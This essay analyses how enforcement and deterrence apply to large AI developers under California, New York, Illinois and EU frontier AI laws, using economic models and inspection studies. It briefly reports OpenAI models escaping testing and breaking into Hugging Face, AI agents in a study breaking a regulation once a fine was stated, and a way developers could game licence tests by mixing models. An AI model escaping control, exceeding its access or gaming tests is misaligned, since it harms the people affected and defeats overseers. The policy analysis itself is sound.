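# Enforcement and Deterrence in AI Safety Regulation of Large Developers

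## The claim, the laws and the authorities that enforce them

Frontier AI safety laws require companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce severe risks from those models, and to report on those risks to the public or an authority. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. The European Union has applied comparable rules since August 2025. All four put their heaviest duties on large developers, a small group of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable models and are big enough to fall under the special provisions.

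A company can ignore a safety obligation in a statute if it works out that nobody will check. The claim at issue is that large developers will do so unless a regulator actively enforces the obligation. Enforcement here means everything an authority does to detect and correct breaches, including formal requests for information, inspections, orders, lawsuits and fines.

### Two versions of the claim

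The strong version of the claim is that safety obligations change the conduct of large developers only if an authority enforces them against the largest of those developers. The weak version is that enforcement increases compliance. It is easy to argue for the weak version and then treat the strong one as proven, so it helps to state in advance what would disprove each.

The strong version of the claim makes enforcement a necessary condition, so one good counterexample would refute it. The counterexample would be a large developer that took a burdensome step because a law required it, when no authority had the means or the intention to act on a refusal. The step must be burdensome because a firm that only adds a new cover page to an existing document hasn't changed its behavior. The law must also be the reason for the step, which is hard to show when customers, critics and worried employees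 may have pushed the firm to take it.

The condition about means and intention matters because a company can fear a fine before anybody has imposed one. Suppose a developer writes its safety framework (its published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks) in December because penalties begin in January. The prospect of enforcement caused the developer to act, although no authority had done anything yet. This case contradicts the strong version if that version is about past enforcement, but not if it is about credible enforcement, which is the more sensible reading. The drawback of that reading is that a defender can always reply that the firm must have expected trouble. The only protection is to settle beforehand what counts as credible, such as legal powers with a known starting date and a staffed office.

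The claim also includes the phrase "against the largest". That half of the claim would be false if large developers changed their conduct after an authority sanctioned a much smaller company, even though enforcement had mattered.

The weak version of the claim is about averages, so one firm that is not deterred by a fine does not refute it. A study would refute it by comparing similar firms that have similar duties but face very different levels of enforcement, and finding no difference in compliance, provided the study was large enough to detect one. The weak version would also be wrong if enforcement made things worse, for instance because lawyers who expected lawsuits told engineers to write less down.

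Evidence for the weak version gives little support to the strong one. If inspections raised compliance in some industry from 70 to 85 percent, the weak version would be right, but we still wouldn't know whether the 70 percent who already complied did so because they feared an inspection.

### Deterrence and other reasons to comply

Deterrence is compliance out of fear of being caught and sanctioned. It is specific when the sanctioned firm changes its own behavior, and general when other firms see the sanction and change theirs. The threat is usually measured by the expected penalty, which is the probability of being caught and sanctioned multiplied by the cost of the sanction. A one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine has an expected penalty of $100,000, so a firm that cared only about money would ignore any duty that cost more than $100,000 to obey.

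Firms have reasons to comply other than the threat of enforcement. They care about their reputations, and their customers can also apply pressure. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* advises businesses that buy AI services to negotiate for audit summaries, transparency reports and prompt notice of incidents. A developer that neglected its duties could then lose contracts even if the attorney general took no action. Some managers and engineers believe the risks are real and would take precautions under any legal regime. Large companies also employ compliance staff who routinely turn statutes into checklists without estimating the odds of a lawsuit for each item.

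Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law, which it had earlier opposed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the request came after OpenAI's own models had escaped testing and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Conviction, a damaged reputation or a preference for rules that also bind competitors could each explain the request. A company's public support for a law is therefore weak evidence about why it would obey one.

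A better test looks at how visible a breach would be. Developers who comply because they fear sanctions should comply much less where nobody could catch a breach, while those who comply out of conviction should comply either way. Frontier AI laws contain duties of both kinds. Anyone can check online whether a developer has published a safety framework, but only insiders, auditors or investigators can find out whether its engineers followed the framework in the week before a release. A perfect record on publication is therefore weak evidence of deterrence, because scrutiny from journalists and customers could also explain it.

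A statute-centred approach to making the laws work relies mainly on the duties, definitions and maximum penalties in the legal text, and its supporters argue about thresholds, deadlines and the size of fines. An enforcement-centred approach relies mainly on an authority that monitors, investigates and sanctions. That authority need not wait for a new statute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggested that existing regulators could handle some of the risks that incident reports reveal, possibly without AI-specific powers.

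No actual law is purely one or the other. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California report after vetoing an earlier safety bill, and its motto was "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes how the motto became law: companies, which hold most of the technical expertise, design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies have the power to check what the companies claim. The trust takes effect with the statute, but verification depends on what those bodies then do.

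### California's law and the two states that followed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the model for the other state laws. According to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), it applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework that covers how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it uses outside evaluators and who inside the company makes sure this happens.

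The framework deals with "catastrophic risk", defined narrowly as the risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by helping to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

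The developer writes the framework, and the law then requires the developer to follow it. This means legislators don't have to guess at good engineering practice, but it also lets each company set part of its own legal exposure. A prosecutor can much more easily prove that a firm broke a promise to run a specific test before every release than a promise to "consider appropriate testing."

Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model, and large ones must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, but most of the term's definition covers only incidents involving death or injury, a gap that the Hugging Face breach later exposed. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it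 to the appropriate police or safety agency within 24 hours.

California divides enforcement between two offices. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, and those reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders will see anonymized totals once a year, starting in 2027. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) adds that private parties cannot sue over breaches of the Act, except for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation.

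New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a different bill but ended up close to California's law. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, and it uses California's thresholds. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the developer can't wait for its own investigation to finish.

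The bigger difference is that New York created an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) with the power to make rules. DIGIT sits inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers must register with it and file risk summaries every quarter. This is a step towards the supervision that banks receive, in which officials with access to a firm's operations oversee it continuously, though quarterly filings fall far short of on-site examination. The attorney general seeks the large fines. Failures in the registration filings carry a separate penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is well under the maximum for one ordinary first violation.

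The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, adds an annual outside audit. A large developer must hire an independent auditor to examine whether it has complied with the framework and disclosure duties. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material, but the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive a redacted copy of the report.

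TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would be making highly subjective judgments without national standards. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that specialist firms and the big accounting companies could do the job, CBS News reported. Both may be right, since competent auditors can exist before there is any agreement on what counts as passing an audit.

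Illinois's duties start on different dates, and the date for incident reports is unclear. The duty to file a disclosure statement begins in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow in January 2028. National Law Review gives 2028 for incident reports too, but the Act's section on incidents contains no such date, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for the law as a whole. On the plain text, the 72-hour reporting duty seems to begin in 2027, and a careful developer would assume that it does.

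### The European rules

The EU AI Act has a wider reach. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Every provider must produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and mitigate that risk, keep records of incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

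The duties applied from August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office received its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. For a year, nobody could fine companies for breaking these rules, which makes that period especially useful for testing the strong claim. According to Mondaq, the office's powers escalate. It can demand documents, as it first did on 29 August. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, then require corrective measures, and in serious cases restrict the model's availability in the EU. A company can also be fined just for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer. Businesses that build on another company's model can lodge complaints too, so the office doesn't have to rely only on what the developer discloses.

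The table sets out the four regimes as of December 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); most duties fall on those with revenue over $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds | All providers of general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties for models with systemic risk |
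| Core duties | Safety framework; transparency reports; summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports in 15 days | As California, plus registration; incident reports in 72 hours | As California, plus annual independent audit and disclosure statement; incident reports in 72 hours | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary; for systemic risk, also risk assessment, incident records and cybersecurity |
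| Authority | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney general; DIGIT implements the Act | Attorney general; emergency management agency receives reports | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for filing failures | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
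| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (disclosure statement); 1 January 2028 (framework, audits) | 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement powers begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, for duties then in force | 2 August 2026 |

The maximum fines in the penalty row differ greatly in scale. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that can count as a large developer, and a smaller share for any larger one. The European maximum rises with turnover above €500 million, where the percentage exceeds the fixed sum, and reaches €300 million for a firm with €10 billion in turnover. The state maximums apply per violation, so fines for many breaches could add up, but a court would have to decide how many violations a single bad decision counts as.

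### Changes since September 2026, and the White House accord

The texts of the four laws appear not to have changed since September 2026. OpenAI's request to California had produced no visible result by November. That month, Ziosi said the state still needed to secure better information on serious incidents, among other things, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* still gave California's reporting limit as 15 days. In New York, Hochul has been considering additions such as a mandatory "kill switch" for models that act out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

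New York's administration has moved faster than its legislation. DIGIT has opened its registration portal, and on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit dedicated to AI enforcement, as National Law Review reports. The staffing and expertise of such offices are a separate problem.

The federal government may also override the state laws or get them struck down. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order is not a statute, however, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) found no federal statute overriding the state laws as of late November. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which make up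 most of the three state laws. One of its two lead sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, now wants a version that keeps stricter state laws in place. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes their AI agenda as still unclear. A developer estimating its expected penalty would have to account for the chance that the state law will no longer be in force.

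The federal government's own contribution so far is a voluntary accord. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the executives' visit as an endorsement of self-regulation over government oversight. A signatory that ignores the accord risks bad press and the president's displeasure, but not a fine.

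Illinois law may offer one indirect route to a sanction, because it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to keep the accord's safeguards while neglecting them could conceivably breach that ban, though such a case would be novel.

The accord is more useful as a comparison. It calls for external auditors but carries no penalty, whereas from 2028 Illinois will require several of the same companies to use them, with a penalty for failing to do so. If the signatories hired serious auditors during 2027, gave them real access and published unwelcome findings, that would weaken the strong claim but not refute it, because the companies might only be preparing for the Illinois requirement.

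### Why so few firms are covered

Most duties in the state laws apply only to companies that exceed thresholds for both computing power and revenue. The reasoning is that catastrophic risk comes from the most capable models, that very few companies can afford to train them, and that those companies can also afford the paperwork. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommend that governments revise them as the technology changes. California's Department of Technology must review the state law's definitions every year to keep up with such changes.

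These laws therefore regulate very few companies. National Law Review says "only a handful" are covered under the Illinois thresholds, with more to come if computing gets cheaper. The examples of frontier models that Bommasani and colleagues gave for March 2025 came from eight developers, three of them Chinese. EU law covers more companies, and the AI Office sent one set of its first requests to over 30, but the EU's systemic-risk duties apply to a much smaller group.

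If a state law covers five companies, a lawsuit against one of them involves a fifth of the regulated industry. That should help general deterrence, because the other four companies' lawyers will read the complaint within a day, whereas in most industries news of a sanction has to reach thousands of scattered firms. With enough staff, an authority could also, in principle, monitor every large developer continuously instead of sampling a few.

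The small number of cases also makes each one riskier to bring. A factory inspectorate that loses one prosecution can repair its standing through hundreds of others. If an attorney general loses the first case under SB 53, the court's ruling may show every large developer how little the duty requires, and a lenient settlement would have a similar effect.

The small number of companies also makes the effects of enforcement hard to measure. With five companies, all reacting to the same news and the same rivals, no statistical method can reliably separate the effect of a lawsuit from everything else that happened that year. Much of the evidence on whether enforcement changes the conduct of very large firms therefore has to come from economic theory and from industries with more firms.

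## What economic models of deterrence predict for very large firms

The standard economic account of law-breaking goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). It holds that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money, and that offenders differ from everybody else in their costs and benefits rather than in their basic motives. Becker's definition of crime includes tax evasion and white-collar offences, so the account extends easily to a company deciding whether to skip a safety test. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell later built on Becker's idea in a general theory of how public authorities should enforce rules.

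### The compliance condition

The model needs four quantities:

- g is the gain from the breach, meaning whatever the company saves or earns by breaking the rule instead of following it.
- p is the probability that an authority detects the breach and sanctions the company.
- F is the penalty, usually a fine.
- L is the other losses that a sanction brings, such as departing customers or a lower share price.

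A company that breaks the rule keeps the whole of g with probability 1 − p. With probability p it ends up with g − F − L. Its expected gain is therefore (1 − p)g + p(g − F − L), which simplifies to g − p(F + L). If complying is worth zero by comparison, a company that cares only about expected money complies when

p(F + L) > g.

Under this condition, enforcement isn't necessary for every duty. If testing pays for itself by catching faults that would drive customers away, g is negative and the company complies even when p is zero. If a duty costs almost nothing, such as posting a document the company has already written, a very small threat is enough. So Becker's reasoning supports the strong claim only for burdensome duties.

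L includes only the losses that follow from a sanction. A journalist or an employee might expose the breach while the authority does nothing. If that happens with probability q and costs the company R, the condition becomes p(F + L) + qR > g. When qR alone exceeds g, the company complies even without a regulator. Duties that outsiders can easily check have a high q.

### A developer with $30 billion in turnover

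Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $30 billion would gain $200 million by skipping a round of tests, mostly because it could release its model sooner. We assume for now that L is zero. A fine of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, cannot deter this breach. Even if p is 1, the developer pays $1 million and keeps $199 million, so hiring more investigators would make no difference. A fine of 3 percent of turnover, the European maximum for a company of this size, comes to $900 million. With that fine, the breach becomes unprofitable once p exceeds 200/900, or about 22 percent.

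Fines for separate violations can add up, but a court would have to find many violations for the total to deter a very large firm. It would need more than 200 at $1 million each, or 68 on the New York and Illinois scale, where fines are higher for later violations. Both figures assume that the developer is certain to be fined.

The required penalty rises quickly as p falls. If the authority catches one such breach in twenty, F has to exceed $4 billion, more than 13 percent of turnover. F is also the fine the developer expects to pay if caught, which may be far below the statutory maximum. If the authority usually settles for a tenth of the European maximum, the developer expects a fine of $90 million, and skipping the tests is profitable even when detection is certain.

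The table shows the lowest p that deters the breach for several values of F and L. In the last column, the gain rises to $1 billion, as might happen if a competitor were about to release a similar model.

| Penalty (F) | Other losses (L) | Lowest p that deters if g is $200 million | Lowest p that deters if g is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | None | Impossible | Impossible |
| $1 million | $300 million | 66% | Impossible |
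| $1 million | $1 billion | 20% | 99.9% |
| $900 million | None | 22% | Impossible |
| $900 million | $300 million | 17% | 83% |
| $900 million | $1 billion | 11% | 53% |

A $1 million fine with $1 billion in other losses deters about as well as a $900 million fine with no other losses. A state lawsuit with a trivial fine could therefore still deter a developer if customers, investors or staff react strongly to it. Their reaction is hard to predict. For example, a business that has built its products on one developer's model may complain but keep using it.

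Orders to stop sales can also cost more than fines. Suppose that a fifth of this developer's turnover came from the EU and the AI Office barred its models there. The developer would lose about $16 million in sales each day, and after 55 days the lost sales would match the maximum fine. Its lost profit would be smaller, since it would also save some costs. The power to halt sales is therefore a larger threat than fines if the developer believes that the office would use it.

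### Cheap fines and costly detection

Becker asked how an authority should choose between a high probability of punishment, p, and a high fine, F. If deterrence were the only aim, he reasoned, the authority could raise p close to 1 and set the punishment above the gain, and offences would almost disappear. But raising p is expensive because investigators and courts cost money, while a fine costs society almost nothing beyond collection because the money only changes hands. Halving p and doubling F keeps the expected penalty the same and halves the work of catching people. For offenders who care only about expected money, this reasoning implies a tiny p and an enormous F.

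The AI laws rule out that approach by capping F. Under a $1 million ceiling, an authority cannot make up for a low p by raising F, so deterrence depends mostly on p and L. The small number of large developers makes a high p less expensive to maintain, because enforcement costs in Becker's model rise with the number of offences as well as with p.

Becker also noted a common view among people with judicial experience that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Early estimates for seven American felonies supported this view. In his model, this happens only if offenders enjoy risk. Doubling the probability of punishment, p, and halving the fine, F, leaves the average loss unchanged but makes the breach less risky, and so less attractive to such offenders. Shareholders with money in many companies may be roughly indifferent to the risk in any one of them, so the same proportional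 increase in p or F would deter them equally. A founder who has staked everything on being first might be closer to Becker's risk-seeking offender, in which case better detection would deter the founder more than larger fines.

A fine can deter a particular breach and still be too small by Polinsky and Shavell's standard. In the simplest version of their theory, the right fine equals the harm divided by p, so that the company's expected fine equals the harm it does to others. Suppose that skipping the tests adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion, and if p is 25 percent the fine should be $4 billion, over four times the European maximum. A fine above $800 million would be enough to deter this breach, because the developer gains only $200 million from it. But with F capped at $900 million and p at 25 percent, a developer still profits on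 average from any breach worth more than $225 million, however much harm it threatens.

### What the simple condition leaves out

A company cannot pay more than it owns. Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), named after the legal term for defendants who are too poor to pay what a court awards. Even a very large company can be in this position if the disaster is large enough. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The victims could recover at most $50 billion, so the risk costs shareholders an expected $50 million, while the total expected harm is $1 billion. Even if the developer were certain to be held liable, it would refuse to spend $200 million on tests that removed the risk, although the tests would be worth five times their cost to society as a whole.

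This weakens the case for relying on lawsuits after a catastrophe, the kind of harm the state laws target. A fine for skipping the tests largely avoids the problem, because the developer can afford $900 million and an authority can impose the fine before anybody is hurt. Shavell made a related argument for using safety regulation alongside private liability. That argument supports checking on developers in advance, but it doesn't establish whether a particular authority can do so.

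The gain from skipping tests, g, includes both the money saved and the value of reaching customers earlier, which rises sharply when a rival is close to a release. In the last column of the table, g is $1 billion, and the maximum European fine no longer deters at any p unless the developer also suffers other losses.

A developer's gain from skipping tests can also depend on whether its competitors skip them. Suppose two developers would each gain $200 million from skipping tests if the other tests, but $1 billion if the other skips, because a developer that tested would then be slower and lose its customers. Each faces an expected penalty of $450 million, half of the European maximum. If each expects the other to test, both test, because the penalty exceeds the gain. If each expects the other to skip, both skip, because the gain exceeds the penalty. The same penalty can therefore lead to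 either outcome, depending on what the developers expect of each other.

In this example, an authority that forced the market leader to test would also lower the follower's gain to $200 million, and the follower would start testing without being sanctioned itself. This is a good theoretical reason to enforce against the largest developers first, but it depends on the assumed payoffs. If a company gains most by skipping tests while its rivals run theirs, each developer that starts complying makes cheating more attractive to the rest.

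Managers make a company's decisions, and their interests can differ from the company's. An executive whose bonus depends on a launch date gains personally from skipping tests, while shareholders pay the fine, possibly after the executive has left. Polinsky and Shavell examined whether employees should face public sanctions in addition to the company's liability. A company can do little more to employees than fire them and withhold their pay, so the threat of a personal penalty may deter them where a corporate fine doesn't. A compliance officer, by contrast, could lose a career over a false statement that costs the company only $1 million, and may therefore insist on more compliance than is in the company's financial interest.

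Investigations and appeals take years, so a company gives the penalty less weight when deciding whether to comply. A company that discounts future costs at 15 percent a year treats a $900 million fine five years away as about $450 million today. The lowest p that deters the $200 million breach then rises from 22 to 45 percent. A developer in a race may discount the future even more, because it expects a lead gained now to pay for any later fine.

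Politics can also keep penalties below the legal maximum. Becker suggested that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe, so a higher F can lower p. An attorney general might similarly hesitate to seek the maximum from a company whose models the state's hospitals use, or whose investment the governor has just welcomed.

### Harrington's puzzle

This arithmetic implies that many ordinary factories should ignore environmental law. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why they don't. *Regulatory Dealing*, a later paper on the same problem, lists the facts behind the puzzle. The US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violators it observes, and those it does pursue can expect a penalty that is small compared with the cost of compliance. Firms nevertheless comply a significant portion of the time.

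Harrington's answer was that firms care about how the authority will treat them in future. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes his model, in which firms move between two inspection groups according to their record. The groups differ in the probability of inspection and the severity of the fine. A firm that fails an inspection in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and a firm that passes there can return. A firm in the strict group that breaks the rule therefore risks a fine and also gives up a chance to return. Economists call this extra pressure enforcement leverage, and it is one more component of L in the compliance condition.

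In a hypothetical example, complying costs a firm $200 million a year, and the fine is $300 million in both groups. Each year the authority inspects 10 percent of the firms in the lenient group and 50 percent of those in the strict group. A firm in the strict group moves to the lenient group after one clean inspection. A firm that thinks only about the current year breaks the rule in either group, because even in the strict group the expected fine is $150 million, less than the cost of complying.

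Now let the firm look ahead and value next year's money at 90 percent of this year's. In the lenient group it saves $200 million a year by breaking the rule and expects to pay $30 million in fines, an advantage of $170 million over a year spent complying in the strict group. Dividing by 0.64, which accounts for discounting and for the chances of changing groups, makes a place in the lenient group worth about $266 million more than one in the strict group. In the strict group the condition is now

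0.5 × ($300 million + 0.9 × $266 million) ≈ $270 million > $200 million,

so the firm complies there. It still breaks the rule in the lenient group, where it spends five years out of six. A compliance rate of one-sixth sounds poor. But if the authority spread the same number of inspections evenly, the expected fine would be $50 million everywhere and no firm would ever comply.

The authority can raise compliance by making it harder to leave the strict group. If passing an inspection leads to release only one time in five, firms spend half their time in the strict group and compliance rises to 50 percent, although this takes more inspections. If it leads to release only one time in ten, release is so unlikely that firms stop trying to earn it and break the rule in both groups.

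Cason and Gangadharan tested the model in a laboratory, with participants who moved between the two groups. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. A simple model of bounded rationality, in which people have limited ability to work out their best choice, explained the difference. The percentages in the table above are also best read as approximate, because a real developer is unlikely to go from breaking a rule at a p of 21 percent to obeying it at 23 percent.

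Harrington's model applies only partly to an industry with a handful of large developers. It uses two groups to ration inspections among many firms, and an authority overseeing five companies may not need to. If the authority watched all five closely all the time, no company could earn lighter oversight by complying, and the authority would lose that leverage. If it did use two groups, it would have to start every developer in the lenient one, since none has a record under a new law. The model then predicts that developers will skip burdensome duties until an inspection catches them.

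The kind of harm also matters. Firms in the lenient group break the rule most of the time, which may be tolerable for a pollutant whose damage depends on the yearly total. But a single untested AI release could cause a catastrophe even if the average compliance rate were high.

*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) points out that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the authority knows their compliance costs. The results may not hold when firms have private information about those costs. Large AI developers range from start-ups to divisions of very rich companies, and outsiders can only guess what a month's delay costs any of them.

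The idea that good standing has value does carry over to large developers. A large developer will deal with the same few officials for years, and a first sanction could bring closer scrutiny of every later release, which might deter the developer more than the fine.

*Regulatory Dealing* offers a different solution to the puzzle, in which the agency tolerates breaches in some contexts to obtain more compliance in others. This seems to suit a small industry better, because the same officials deal with each developer on many duties at once. A state agency might overlook a late filing in exchange for seeing a developer's test results early. Outsiders would struggle to tell such a bargain from weak enforcement, so the number of fines is an unreliable measure of how much an agency achieves.

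An authority can also target firms before any of them offends. Garvie and Keeler modelled a pollution regulator with limited powers and resources, and found that in most circumstances it devotes more of those resources to firms with higher abatement costs and imposes higher penalties on them. An AI regulator could similarly concentrate on the developer with the most to gain from a breach, perhaps one that has just fallen behind a rival. This would work from the first day of a law, if the regulator could identify that developer.

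### Regulators who see only noisy test results

The compliance condition assumes that an authority never sanctions a compliant company. With AI models that is optimistic, because a test covers only a sample of what a model might do, and a safe model can fail by bad luck. Let e be the probability of a mistaken sanction. Complying now has an expected cost of e(F + L), and the condition becomes

(p − e)(F + L) > g.

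Suppose F is $900 million, L is zero, p is 30 percent and e is 10 percent. The left side is then $180 million, which is less than the $200 million cost of the tests, so the developer skips them. If the authority made no mistakes, the left side would be $270 million and the developer would run the tests. Polinsky and Shavell also concluded that mistakes in either direction weaken deterrence.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator in roughly this position, which can query a model but not look inside it, and has only a limited number of test results. The regulator charges companies a fee to enter the market and offers them licences whose value depends on how their models perform in tests. The aim is for every company to expect to earn back more than the fee if, and only if, its model is compliant. Companies that know their own models then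 sort themselves by deciding whether to enter, so the regulator doesn't have to hunt for offenders.

For instance, suppose the fee is $100 million and a licence is worth $200 million to a company whose model passes and nothing to one whose model fails. If compliant models pass 95 percent of the time, their developers expect to gain $190 million, which is more than the fee, so they enter. If non-compliant models pass 30 percent of the time, their developers expect to gain only $60 million, so they stay out even though some of their models would pass.

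Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can work perfectly only if the set of test-result distributions that count as non-compliant is closed and convex. Convexity, the condition with practical consequences, means that if two models are both non-compliant, switching between them at random must also count as non-compliant.

Checklists usually fail this requirement. A rule might require a model to refuse more than 80 percent of dangerous requests in both biology and cybersecurity. One model refuses 70 percent of the biology requests and all of the cybersecurity ones, and another does the reverse, so both break the rule. A developer that sends each request to one of them at random gets an average of 85 percent in both subjects and passes, without having improved either model. The regulator could refuse licences to anything that looks like such a mixture, but it would also reject a single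 model that refuses 85 percent of the requests in each subject.

Before writing a test into law, legislators can use the theorem to check whether developers could game it. The theorem is a weaker guide to how large developers would behave. Singh and colleagues assume that companies are rational and that one company's outcome doesn't depend on what the others do, which leaves out the race between developers. Their experiments concern fairness and models that rely on misleading features of the data, not catastrophic risk. None of the four AI laws makes the right to sell a model depend on a licence of this kind. The theorem also applies only to rules about a model's observable behavior, whereas many safety obligations concern what the company does, such as whether it followed its own safety framework.

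Researchers have also begun to use language models to simulate compliance decisions. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant choosing a supplier. A regulation required an environmental certificate, and suppliers that had one charged nearly twice as much as the others. Compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent across the models. When the prompt commanded compliance and mentioned no fine, Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied every time, but a small and unlikely fine cut its compliance to 34 percent. Five of the twelve models complied every time in both conditions. Becker's model cannot explain the drop, because in it the threat of a fine, however weak, never makes a breach more attractive. Okamoto and colleagues think that stating the price of a breach turned a prohibition into a cost-benefit calculation, as researchers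 have reported in people. Such simulations can show how AI agents working for companies might handle rules, and they are an inexpensive way to find hypotheses about how a law's wording affects compliance. They are poor evidence about the companies themselves, because a chatbot reacting to a few sentences has no shareholders or legal department and loses nothing when it pays an imaginary fine. It may also be repeating patterns from the many human discussions of fines in its training data.

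## Experiments and surveys from other regulated industries

Workplaces that safety inspectors have visited often have worse injury records than others, because inspectors go where accidents have happened or workers have complained. Injury rates also tend to fall after a sudden rise, whether or not an inspector visits. A simple comparison can make inspections look harmful, or far more effective than they are, depending on which firms and years it covers. The most reliable studies use cases in which chance, or something close to it, determined which firms an authority inspected or exposed.

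### Random inspections of dangerous workplaces

Between 1996 and 2006 California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms from the same industries and regions. Levine (2012) gave the main results in testimony to a House subcommittee. Relative to the control group, injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of workers' compensation claims by 26 percent. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. Inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, firm survival or sales, though the sales estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8 percent.

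The team counted injuries from compensation claims rather than from the logs that firms keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find gaps in those logs and order firms to fill them, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries while the real number falls. Levine gave an example from the late 1980s, when the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled.

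The California result is limited to single-site firms, which had about 34 employees on average. The method also could not measure how the threat of inspection affected firms that inspectors didn't visit. The experiment was weaker than its title suggests, because the researchers didn't have the full list from which Cal/OSHA drew its random sample and had to build a control group by matching. The Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence as "moderate" for this reason.

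Fear of penalties may also explain only part of the 9.4 percent. An inspector who points out a missing guardrail can prevent an injury even if the firm doesn't fear a penalty. Levine acknowledged that firms might have improved because they fixed a cited violation, learned something from the inspector or paid more attention to safety afterwards. The study therefore measures the overall effect of inspections and doesn't isolate deterrence.

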